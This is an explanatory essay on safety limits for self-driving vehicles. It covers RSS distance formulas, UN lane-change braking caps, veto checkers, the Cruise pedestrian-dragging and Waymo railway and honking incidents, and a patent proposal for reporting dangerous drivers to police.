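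Names alone aren't enough, because the planner chooses between paths, and a path that closes a gap can look like an ordinary lane change. Each entry needs conditions that software can measure. For a vehicle that has classified another driver as a threat, the list might look like this (the number is illustrative):

| Permitted response | Condition | What the condition rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
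| Slowing down | Harder than 1 m/s² only for something ahead | Braking to scare off a tailgater |
| Changing lane | The other driver isn't already moving into that space | Closing a gap |
| Driving slower than the traffic allows | The vehicle lets people behind it pass as soon as it can | Boxing in |
| Taking another route | The vehicle obeys the usual traffic rules | Cutting across lanes to reach an exit |
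| Stopping | The vehicle stops out of the traffic if it can | Parking as a roadblock |

Among existing rules, the closest to such a list is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists while a person stays ready to take over. The March 2023 text allows the system to cross a lane marking deliberately only to change lane under the regulation's procedure, evade an imminent collision, make way for emergency vehicles, or get round an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. None of these exceptions would have allowed Sadigh's simulated car to straddle two lanes to make another driver move sideways.

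The entry for ordinary lane changes is loose because the regulation requires a reason but only gives examples, such as overtaking a slower vehicle. A developer could argue that keeping a dangerous driver from passing is also a reason. A designer's own list should name every acceptable reason and allow no others.

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), on steering equipment, sets limits on emergency steering that apply however serious the danger ahead is. An emergency steering function may not take the car off the road or across a lane marking, except to bring it back if it was already drifting or changing lane. On a side without a marking, it may move the car at most 0.75 m.

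### A checker that can veto the planner

The checker is a separate program that tests each path the planner proposes against the limits. If a path fails, the planner has to propose another or the vehicle switches to its fallback. Waymo's onboard layer for checking trajectories serves a similar purpose.

Engineers can enforce such limits in several ways. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, thoroughly tested one takes over when a monitor detects that the machine is nearing a limit. In Certified Control, the main software must supply evidence that its next action is safe, and a small checker tests that evidence. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the safety model described below, cites both designs. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to research on supervisory layers that keep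 a vehicle in a low-risk state after its main driving functions fail.

A checker's main advantage is that it can be small. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated that showing a vehicle causes no more than one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, at an average of 30 mph. Changing a single line of the planning code would mean starting again. A checker made of a few formulas can stay the same while the planner changes, and engineers can prove properties of it, though it covers only the faults it was built to catch.

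The checker shouldn't receive the threat label. If it did, a later engineer could add an exception for drivers with a high score, turning the limit into another threshold. The planner can still use the label to leave more room. No operating mode should switch the checker off, including the override that some people want for vehicles under attack, which a later section covers.

The checker also needs to detect objects independently of the planner. If it relies on the planner's list of objects and that list leaves out a cyclist, the checker will approve a path through the cyclist. A second detection system that builds its own list from other sensors makes this less likely, but heavy rain or a parked van can hide the cyclist from both systems.

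### The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is the best-known set of rules for such a checker. Like the proposal by D'Amato and colleagues, it starts from the legal duty of care, but it turns the duty into formulas. It has five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
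- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way, because other people have to give it.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first rule requires a safe distance. The formula imagines a bad case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind is accelerating at that moment, continues to accelerate until it responds, and then brakes firmly:

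safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + a_accel × ρ)² ÷ (2 × a_brake) − v_f² ÷ (2 × a_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at up to a_accel before it responds and brakes at a_brake or harder afterwards, while the front car brakes at up to a_front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

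In the running example, the self-driving vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the weaving car at 20 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the vehicle and 8 m/s² for the weaving car, the formula gives:

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 25 = 72.25 m

The actual gap is 40 m, so the vehicle is already too close, even though the time to collision is a comfortable 8 seconds. The formula also gives a sensible answer when the two cars have the same speed, which the simpler measures of collision risk can't do:

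| Situation | Gap | Time to collision | Safe distance under RSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sighting | 40 m | 8 s | 72 m |
| The weaving car slows to 15 m/s | 40 m | 4 s | 83 m |
| It cuts in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s | 10 m | 2 s | 72 m |
| It cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s | 10 m | none | 58 m |

Under RSS, once the gap is too short, the vehicle may do anything for the first half-second except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. If it holds its speed for the half-second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is safe again after about 1.5 seconds of braking, when the vehicle is travelling at 19 m/s and is about 34 m behind the vehicle ahead.

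The gentler plan from the start of the running example, which left 30 m between the cars, would fail this check, because these values require about 40 m even when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. But a vehicle that first saw the weaving car from 200 m away could have slowed at less than 0.1 m/s² and matched its speed by the time it was 40 m behind. Most of the hard braking that RSS requires here results from seeing the car late.

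RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and it counts a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Suppose the vehicle is passing the weaving car in the next lane, and that car drifts towards it at 1 m/s. With sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², sideways braking of 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the safe distance is about 1.6 m. If the gap falls below the safe distance while the cars are alongside, each car has to stop moving towards the other.

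The checker calculates these limits separately for each nearby car and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that the separate limits don't conflict when the cars share a road layout. To avoid such a conflict, the rules don't require the car in front to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, since it might have to brake for a third car at the same moment.

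The fifth rule requires the vehicle to take a legal evasive manoeuvre, if one exists, when another driver fails to respond properly and a crash would follow. A legal manoeuvre must avoid the collision assuming the other car keeps doing what it is doing, and its initial acceleration must respect the vehicle's duties to everyone else. So the vehicle can't swerve towards a motorcyclist to escape a reckless car. It also can't treat blocking the other car as an evasive manoeuvre, because blocking works only if the other driver changes course.

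Outside that rule, RSS still permits a lot of interference. A front car with a tailgater behind it may brake at up to a_front, which is 8 m/s² in this example. A vehicle that braked at 6 m/s² to frighten a tailgater would therefore comply, and so would one that drove slowly beside a lorry at proper distances. RSS sets out who is responsible for avoiding a crash. It was not designed to stop one driver from frightening or obstructing another, so the permitted list and the braking cap have to do that.

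### Who decides what is reasonable

The most obvious objection to RSS is that somebody has to choose the numbers. For the weaving car, one changed assumption can turn a dangerous gap into a safe one:

| Assumption | Safe distance | Is 40 m enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The values above | 72 m | No |
| The vehicle will brake at 7 m/s² | 36 m | Yes |
| The road is slippery and the vehicle manages only 2 m/s² | 157 m | No |
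| The vehicle takes 1 s to respond | 92 m | No |
| The weaving car could stop instantly | 97 m | No |

A developer can thus shorten the gaps by committing the vehicle to brake harder, but the driver behind has to deal with that braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the values trade safety against usefulness. If the vehicle assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, it would have to keep as much distance from a moving car as from a parked one, and traffic wouldn't flow. The researchers want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

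Even a regulator can't know how well each car brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS as part of a project to validate and improve it (Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's owner). They note that the car in front can stop faster than expected because of better tyres, upgraded brakes or even the driver's leg strength. The self-driving vehicle may stop more slowly than expected because its brakes are worn or wet, or because it is going downhill or round a bend, where turning leaves the tyres less grip for braking. Sensor errors add uncertainty that no proof can remove.

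Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a crash that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s. The car behind holds that speed for 0.5 s, then brakes at 8 m/s², while the car in front can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car behind stops so much sooner. But the car behind would hit the one in front before either stopped unless it started at least 1 m back. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover such cases, which the original proof excluded by assuming that the front car brakes harder.

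They handle the uncertainty by dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a dry, flat road or an icy hill, and proving the rules safe within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has picked the right region, which is easier to think about than a formula full of guesses. The vehicle can also keep long gaps on ice without keeping them everywhere. But the choice of region is still a guess, and a patch of ice in the shade can make it wrong in the middle of a manoeuvre.

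*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that cars following the model's lengthways rules don't collide. It also derived monitors that compare simulated driving with the model. The proof is good evidence that the logic is sound, but it depends on the same assumptions about braking.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits on driving behavior from recorded traffic in four kinds of scenario, choosing values that drivers exceed at a known rate. This makes the definition of "reasonable" behavior less arbitrary, but it helps less with dangerous drivers, who are disproportionately likely to exceed the limits.

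A deeper criticism is that RSS assumes other drivers behave reasonably, which a driver labelled a threat is not doing. Its proof that nobody crashes applies only if everyone follows the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can be safe from every possible action by others, since a car surrounded on a motorway can't escape if its neighbours decide to hit it, and could avoid that situation only by not driving at all. I find this convincing as far as the guarantee goes, but a planner can still leave extra room around a driver who has been weaving for a minute.

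What counts as reasonable also varies by place, so a merge that is normal in one city may be rude in another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expressed RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

IEEE 2846, an industry standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2022), defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must consider. The working group's slides, IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), use the example of a pedestrian near the road. A passing driver has to consider what the pedestrian might reasonably do, but doesn't normally expect a sudden sideways leap into the traffic. The working group has since completed an amendment and separate guidance on using the standard.

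IEEE 2846 covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024). Nimonik, which distributes standards, describes errors in perception and prediction as outside the standard's scope. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard contains no conformity test, doesn't prescribe what the self-driving vehicle should do, and doesn't guarantee that two vehicles that follow it will be safe around each other.

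An assessor can therefore use IEEE 2846 to check whether a developer has allowed for sudden braking ahead, but not whether the self-driving vehicle will itself brake suddenly to interfere with another driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* proposes a framework for what IEEE 2846 leaves out, which is what other people may reasonably expect from the self-driving vehicle. A limit on interference would fit naturally in that framework.

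### How much braking a lane change may impose

The UN's lane-change rules do put a number on what the vehicle may do to others. Regulation 79, in its 2018 text, covers systems that change lane after the driver switches on the indicator. The system must cancel the change if an approaching car would have to brake at more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second behind. The minimum distance is:

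critical distance = (v_rear − v) × 0.4 s + (v_rear − v)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + v × 1 s

Here v is the speed of the car changing lane and v_rear is the speed of the approaching car, up to 130 km/h. Suppose the self-driving vehicle has slowed to 20 m/s behind the weaving car and wants to move into a faster lane, where a car is approaching at 30 m/s:

critical distance = 4 + 16.7 + 20 = 40.7 m

If the other car is closer than that, the vehicle has to wait. The last term, the one-second gap, gives the other driver more time to react. Few drivers start braking within 0.4 seconds, but in this example a driver who took 2.4 seconds and then braked at 3 m/s² would still just avoid contact.

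Regulation 157 uses the same limit for ordinary lane changes, with two additions. The vehicle should aim not to make the approaching car brake at all, particularly if the change isn't urgent. The calculation can use 0.4 seconds only if the vehicle has been moving sideways within its lane, with the approaching car in full view of its sensors, for at least a second before it crosses the line. That movement gives the other driver a second's notice. Otherwise, the calculation must use 1.4 seconds.

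The limits loosen when the vehicle is making what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop after a failure or when the person doesn't take over. With the same two speeds, the distances are:

| Lane change | Braking imposed | Braking starts after | Gap kept | Distance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with a second's notice | 3 m/s² | 0.4 s | 1 s | 41 m |
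| Ordinary, without it | 3 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1 s | 51 m |
| To the hard shoulder during a controlled stop, with notice | 3.7 m/s² | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | 28 m |

Even if the sensors detect nobody behind, the vehicle must allow for a car approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s would need sensors that reach about 129 m behind it. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) also restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. All 37 countries present for the vote supported it.

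The limits on braking during and after a lane change may be the most useful provisions for preventing interference. The vehicle must not brake at more than 2 m/s² while changing into an ordinary lane. If it ends up close in front of another driver, the same limit applies for at least two seconds after the lane change. Both rules have exceptions, mainly for imminent collisions, but they prevent a vehicle from cutting in front of another driver and immediately braking hard.

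The UN rule allows lane changes into smaller gaps than RSS does. For a car approaching at 30 m/s, the RSS values used above would require 110 m instead of 41, since RSS allows for the vehicle braking as hard as it can once it is in front. A checker that applied both rules would have to use the larger distance, and in busy traffic the vehicle might never change lane. Germany made a similar complaint about the UN's shorter distance, arguing in a since-superseded proposal on GlobalAutoRegs that the Regulation 79 formula requires gaps that don't occur in some traffic. The proposal would have let manufacturers use their own formula as long as they kept the safety principle. That might be fine if the formula were public. Otherwise, a manufacturer could easily hide in it the assumption that everyone else will give way.

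A bigger limitation is that the cap covers only lane changes. A vehicle that stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s² in front of a tailgater doesn't violate it. Regulation 157 discourages harsher braking by treating anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which is meant for imminent collisions. For evasive lane crossings in an emergency, the regulation replaces the numerical limit with a ban on making another car decelerate "unmanageably". These rules don't apply to robotaxis, which have nobody in the driving seat to take over, but a robotaxi developer could already adopt the cap and extend it to braking within a lane.

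### When pulling over was the wrong thing to do

A vehicle's fallback can do harm even if nothing in its programming is meant to. Under Regulation 157, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights, slows at no more than 4 m/s² if possible, and stops where the risk is lowest. It may then move off again only if a person tells it to. To choose where to stop, the software must correctly interpret what has happened.

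On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Smart Cities Dive, the robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph (about 8 m/s). It stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), causing serious injuries.

Most of what the public knows about the software comes from a report that Cruise commissioned. Koopman (2024), who used the report to study the crash, says it consists of a 109-page review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the review does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. This is a reason for caution about the review of the company's conduct, but the technical findings are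 unflattering to Cruise.

Exponent found that the robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car correctly before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, which was its response to side impacts. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of the pedestrian's body was out of the lidar's view, and that the vehicle could have made an emergency stop in place.

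Two other errors made things worse. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the robotaxi failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb and so had little reason to move. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of its left-side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked her.

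Pulling over after a minor bump clears the lane for other traffic, but it could drag a person trapped under the vehicle, which is far worse than blocking the lane. If blocking the lane causes 1 unit of harm and dragging a person causes 1,000, the vehicle should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000. A single classification of the impact can't provide that much confidence.

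A distance checker that used the same list of objects wouldn't have helped, because the list no longer included the woman. A rule limiting the vehicle's actions might have helped. It could require a vehicle that has hit something it can't confidently identify to stay where it is until a separate check shows that nobody is under or beside it. In this case, the check could have started with the camera that saw her legs.

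### The Waymo at the railway crossing

Staying put isn't always safe either. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped between a railway crossing's barrier arm and the tracks as a train went by. The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* (2026) describes a video in which the arm rests on the car's roof.

Waymo told the local station KXAN that the lights had only just started to flash, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. The company said the vehicle had calculated that it couldn't stop before the arm without braking so hard that someone might hit it from behind. So it braked more gently and stopped past the arm, more than 2.5 m before the tracks. The train would have passed closer than that, because trains are wider than their rails.

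The worry about rear-end crashes had some basis. In 48 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Hard braking can't explain all of these, because in half of them the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, but in 13 the Waymo was moving.

Some invented figures show the choice the vehicle may have faced. Suppose it was travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m before the arm, with a car 10 m behind it at the same speed and a driver who takes a second to react:

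| Where the vehicle stops | Its own braking | Braking imposed on the car behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the arm | 5.6 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 3 m past the arm | 4.9 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |

The second option demands less of the driver behind, who would otherwise have to take the car close to its physical limits. But it puts the self-driving vehicle next to a moving train. If the car behind still hits the vehicle, the impact could push it onto the tracks.

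Driving on might have been better than either. US federal rules require crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives, and a car travelling at 15 m/s needs only a few seconds to clear a typical crossing. But traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for flashing lights, and driving on is dangerous if there is a queue on the far side. Human drivers have the same problem when the lights start flashing just as they reach the crossing.

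A braking cap that is lifted only for a predicted collision would stay in place here, because stopping short of the tracks isn't a collision. The developer needs to mark the space between the arm and the tracks as a place where the vehicle must never plan to stop. The vehicle would then brake hard enough to stop before the arm or, if it couldn't, clear the crossing. Waymo's immediate response was simpler: it restricted some of its routes, according to a report from the Spokane television station KREM 2 carried by Ground News (2026).

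## Deciding when to sound the horn or report a driver

A self-driving car can harm people who have done nothing wrong without touching them, for example by honking outside a bedroom window at four in the morning or reporting a stranger's licence plate to the police. Limits on braking and steering don't cover these actions. Self-driving cars have used their horns for years, so there is more evidence about honking than about reporting.

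### How Google taught its cars to honk

Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016), originally Google's monthly report for May, describes how the company trained its cars to honk. The engineers wanted a car to honk when this might alert another driver to its presence, such as one swerving into its lane or backing out of a blind driveway.

At first, Google's self-driving cars played the horn only inside the cabin. Test drivers noted whether each honk was appropriate, and engineers used their notes to refine the software. It had to learn, for instance, that a car facing the wrong way might be about to drive down the wrong side of the road or might be halfway through a three-point turn. As the software improved, Google let the cars sound the horn outside the cabin. They gave two short, quiet pips to a car slowly reversing towards them and one long, loud honk in an emergency.

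Playing the horn only inside the car lets testers find false alarms without disturbing anyone outside, but it can't show how other drivers would respond. Google hoped its cars would eventually learn to predict those responses, which could help them choose between a short, quiet honk and a long, loud one. But if the planner is rewarded when other drivers respond, it may learn to use the horn to hurry people out of its way. A safer design has the planner choose a path that works even if nobody hears the horn.

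The other driver also needs time to act. Suppose a car reverses at 1 m/s towards a stationary self-driving car, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the horn and then brakes at 2 m/s²:

distance needed = (1 m/s × 1.5 s) + (1 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) = 1.75 m

A honk at 3 m would prevent the bump, but one at 1.5 m would come too late. On a motorway, a car drifting sideways at 1 m/s would also move 1.5 m, most of the space between cars in neighbouring lanes, before its driver reacted. The horn is therefore most useful at low speeds. At high speeds, the vehicle has to brake or steer without waiting to see whether the honk worked.

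### Why parked robotaxis honked at each other

Waymo's cars began honking at each other on 28 July 2024 in a San Francisco parking lot where they waited between rides, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. In CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, the company explained that it had recently added a feature that made its cars honk when another car reversed too close to them. Waymo said the feature worked well in the city, but it hadn't expected the feature to operate so often in its own lots.

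Digital Trends reported that parked Waymos seemed to honk whenever another Waymo reversed into a space nearby. The parked cars correctly detected a vehicle reversing towards them, so more accurate detection of reversing vehicles would not have helped. According to NBC Bay Area, each car failed to recognise the other as a Waymo and honked as it would at a human driver. If 25 cars each reverse into a space once a night and two parked cars honk each time, residents hear 50 warnings a night that no driver needs.

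Waymo's first update quietened the lot but not the streets around it. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that the following night, several cars missed the lot, backed up in a cul-de-sac beside an apartment building and honked. Waymo stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac, and a couple of quiet days followed. Then so many cars returned at once that a queue formed on the road outside. One car reversed towards the car behind it, which honked and reversed too, setting off the next car in line.

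The reversing was potentially more serious than the honking, though most coverage treated this as a noise problem. Backing away from a reversing car is a form of avoidance that makes sense for one car with free space behind it. In the queue, each car that backed away became a reversing car for the one behind. With ten cars in line, one car's manoeuvre could produce nine honks and leave the last car backing towards whatever was behind it, such as a cyclist, and muting the horns would not have prevented that. A vehicle should check what its escape will make the next road user do, and should usually stay where it is if the car in front has stopped.

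Waymo's director of product and operations, Vishay Nihalani, later apologised on a livestream that a resident, Sophia Tung, had set up to film the lot. NBC Bay Area reported that a couple of software fixes had stopped the cars from honking at each other in and around the lot. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* adds that Waymo had intended the honking feature for public roads, not for idling cars.

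A rule that depends on location can fail once the queue reaches the street. Telling the cars not to honk at other driverless cars would have worked in the lot, the cul-de-sac and the road, as long as they could recognise them reliably. A cap on honks per minute would also limit noise from causes nobody has anticipated, and Google's 2013 list of signs of an aggressive driver included overusing the horn.

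A trial like the one in 2016 would probably have missed this fault, since a tester judging honks in one car on public roads wouldn't encounter a lot full of empty cars. By 2024 nobody was in the cars to note bad honks, so the neighbours had to. One of them, Randol White, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* that there was nobody at the lot to talk to. Residents told NBC Bay Area that Waymo responded only after the livestreams and press coverage. An operator that removes the test driver needs another way to learn about false alarms, and could start with a phone number that somebody answers at night.

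### A proposal to detect and report dangerous drivers

*Dangerous road user detection and response*, a US patent application published on 16 February 2023, proposes both sounding the horn and reporting a driver to the police. A honk lasts only a second or two, but a police report can affect a person for years. The application shows what its inventors had in mind, but it is not evidence that any vehicle on the road does either.

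The system looks for drunk, distracted or aggressive road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. The signs would include weaving, tailgating, sudden braking, near collisions, slow reactions and behaviour that differs from what the vehicle predicted. One version grades other drivers with the algorithms that score the vehicle's own planned paths. This would save engineering work, but it could penalise people for driving unlike a robotaxi. For example, someone who crosses a lane line to give a cyclist more room might score badly.

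The vehicle first tries to avoid the other driver. It can leave more space, change lane or take another route. If a distracted driver is close behind, it can brake more gently than usual, the opposite of braking to scare off a tailgater. It can also tell its passengers why it is driving defensively.

In the application, the vehicle also warns surrounding drivers about the dangerous one by sounding its horn and flashing its headlights and taillights. Those drivers would have to guess which car the warning was about, and some might mistake flashing taillights for braking. A more targeted warning would be easier to understand. *Driving automation device to mitigate the risk of other road users*, a Toyota patent (Domeyer, Austin and Lenneman, 2024), describes a vehicle that assesses risks to the road users around it and signals a threat to those concerned.

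Alerting other vehicles in the fleet is less likely to startle anyone than sounding the horn. The vehicle would send the dangerous driver's location and projected path to nearby self-driving vehicles so they could keep clear. They should treat the alert as old evidence from one source, or they will count the same swerve twice.

The fleet could also label a neighbourhood "high risk" because its vehicles detected many dangerous drivers there, and then route around it. A raw count would mostly measure how much the fleet drives in each neighbourhood. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, vehicles that pass 50,000 harmless drivers in one neighbourhood produce 500 false flags, while those that pass 5,000 in another produce 50. The first would look ten times as dangerous even if people drove equally well in both. If the fleet then stayed away, residents would wait longer for a ride and the vehicles would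 gather no new evidence to correct the label. Dividing the flags by the number of drivers seen would correct for the difference in driving, and an expiry date on the label would help by letting vehicles return and gather new evidence.

### When a past conviction raises the rating

The application would also let the registered owner's record affect how the vehicle rates the driving it sees. The vehicle sends images, for example of a licence plate, to the police or another authority, which can reply with information about the owner. In the application's example, a car is swerving and its registered owner has two offences for driving under the influence, so the system gives the car a high rating for dangerous driving.

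This has some basis, since someone who has repeatedly driven drunk is presumably more likely than average to do it again. Suppose that cars with such owners are five times as likely as other cars to have a dangerous driver at the wheel. With the detector described earlier, a single flag on one of these cars would mean a 32% chance of danger instead of 8.7%. About two-thirds of their flagged drivers would still be harmless.

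The record also belongs to the owner, who may not be the one driving. A daughter driving her father's car would get a worse rating because of his offences. If someone else drives on three trips out of ten, and that person is no more dangerous than average, the factor of five drops to 3.8 and the probability to about 27%.

The owner's record makes no difference to avoidance, because a single flag already justifies giving a driver more room. It matters only for responses with a higher threshold, such as a police report. If that threshold were 20%, two drivers could swerve around the same pothole and the vehicle would report only the one whose car had a convicted owner.

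The police might then count the record twice, once in the vehicle's rating and again when they look up the plate. The vehicle can avoid this by reporting only what it observed. Leaving out the vehicle's own lookup also protects privacy, because the application has the vehicle send images while its assessment of the driver is still uncertain. The police would receive pictures of harmless people even if the vehicle stopped classifying them as threats a few seconds later.

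### What a false report costs

The proposed report can include video, the car's location, its plate and model, and images of the driver's face and movements. The police could use the location to find traffic cameras along the car's expected route and record the driver there.

A report's effect on a harmless driver depends on what the police do next. An officer might glance at the car and drive on, or might stop the driver for a breath test and make them late for work. In a bad case, a frightened driver or a nervous officer makes the stop dangerous. The earlier formula shows how much this matters. All the harm values in the table are invented. It keeps the harm of missing a dangerous driver at 100 and assumes that the police prevent that harm whenever they reach the car.

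| What the police do | Harm to a harmless driver | Threshold for reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch the car in passing | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Stop it for 15 minutes | 5 | 4.8% |
| Arrest the driver | 100 | 50% |

The police won't reach every car, but this barely changes the thresholds, because a report that nobody follows up neither prevents a crash nor delays anyone (though the images may stay on file). At 8.7%, a single flag would justify a report if the police only made short stops, but not if they made arrests. The developer doesn't control how the police respond, so it needs to consult them to set this threshold sensibly.

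The formula also applies to each report separately, so it doesn't account for the total time spent on false reports. If the police spent 15 minutes stopping each harmless driver flagged by the imaginary fleet, they would need about 5,600 hours a day. Officers would soon ignore the reports, including the roughly 2,100 correct ones. This is a strong reason to set the threshold far higher than 4.8%, or to report only a few kinds of extreme driving.

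A harmless driver may also find it hard to dispute a report. If the clip begins with a swerve and leaves out the pothole that caused it, the driver looks guilty. A fair report would include the seconds before the swerve and a view of the road.

In the application, the vehicle can report a driver automatically, or a passenger or a remote assistant (a person outside the vehicle who helps it) can confirm the danger first. In one version, the display points out a suspicious driver and prompts the passenger to say whether the report is correct. Most passengers won't have been watching that car, and some will trust the display. Because their answers also help train the detector, wrong confirmations could reinforce the detector's mistakes.

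### How far the comparison with a motorist goes

The application's main argument for automatic reports is that the authorities often encourage motorists to call about suspected drunk drivers, and a self-driving vehicle would provide "the same types of alerts". The authorities do encourage such calls, as Minnesota's advice to call 911 shows.

In some respects, a vehicle's report would be more reliable than a human caller's. The vehicle can measure speed and save a recording, and its report wouldn't be motivated by a grudge. The police could watch the recording instead of relying on a caller's memory.

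But a motorist usually calls the police because something alarmed them, whereas the fleet would rate every driver it passed. A motorist who met 500 drivers a day and reported them as readily as the imaginary detector would call the police about five times a day, which no police force encourages.

The dispatcher can also ask a caller questions, such as whether the car was avoiding something, but when the report is an automatic message, nobody can answer them unless the operator has someone on duty. A motorist normally loses sight of the car after a few minutes, while a fleet and a network of cameras could follow it across a city. That might help a harmless driver, since officers could see that the car was now driving normally, but one false alarm could also put an innocent person under surveillance for the rest of the trip.

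The comparison therefore supports having an operator's staff watch the recording and occasionally call the police about something serious, giving the plate, the place and what the car did. A car going the wrong way on a motorway is a good example, because it is urgent and anybody can see the danger without a driver-behaviour score. The sleeping Tesla driver is another, if the self-driving vehicle's cameras can see the driver clearly. The comparison doesn't support an automatic stream of ratings, faces and criminal records.

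### How connected vehicles report false messages

Engineers have already designed a more careful reporting system for a different problem, false messages from connected vehicles. These vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, along with warnings about hazards such as traffic jams. Each message carries a certificate, a digital credential showing that the sender belongs to the system, but a faulty or malicious sender can still send false information with a valid certificate.

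ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2*, a European standard whose current version dates from January 2026, specifies how a vehicle reports a sender that is misbehaving, which means transmitting false, misleading or unauthorised information, deliberately or not. The definition covers a careful driver's car if its broken positioning unit makes it broadcast the wrong position, but not drunk driving in a car that broadcasts its position correctly.

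The receiving vehicle checks each message for several kinds of error:

- The message contains an impossible value, such as a lorry's speed given as 100 m/s.
- It contradicts an earlier message from the same sender.
- It contradicts the map, for example by placing a car inside a building.
- It contradicts what the receiving vehicle's own sensors detect.
- It contradicts a different type of message from the same sender, or a message from another sender.

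Suppose a car broadcasts a steady speed of 30 m/s, but two messages sent one second apart show that it moved only 15 m. A report of this mismatch must include the original messages so that the Misbehaviour Authority, the central body that receives the report, can repeat the calculation. It has no comparable way to check a report that a driver seemed "aggressive".

The vehicle may react locally in the meantime. The ETSI standard leaves the reaction to developers but gives the example of informing other applications on board. A developer could have those applications ignore the suspect sender. The vehicle must still avoid the sender's car, which is somewhere on the road even if it broadcasts a false position.

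The authority decides whether to exclude a sender from the whole system, after collecting reports from different vehicles and investigating. If it revokes a certificate, other vehicles can use a published list to identify the sender and stop trusting its messages. The bodies that issue certificates check a separate denylist so that they don't give the sender new ones. If the problem is a broken positioning unit, a software update might be enough. This process doesn't run in real time, so the reporting vehicle doesn't wait for it.

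The safeguards are stricter than those in the patent application, although the possible consequences are much milder:

| | Misbehaviour report under the ETSI standard | Police report in the patent application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | False messages | Dangerous driving |
| Evidence | Original messages, always included | Images, video or location, as available |
| Identity of the person reported | Temporary pseudonym | Licence plate, possibly the driver's face |
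| Repeat reports of one event | Forbidden | No stated limit |
| Possible result | Loss of trust in the car's messages | Police stop or prosecution |

ETSI also describes an optional check on whether the reporting vehicle is reliable. Without this check, a vehicle with a faulty sensor could wrongly report every honest sender it met.

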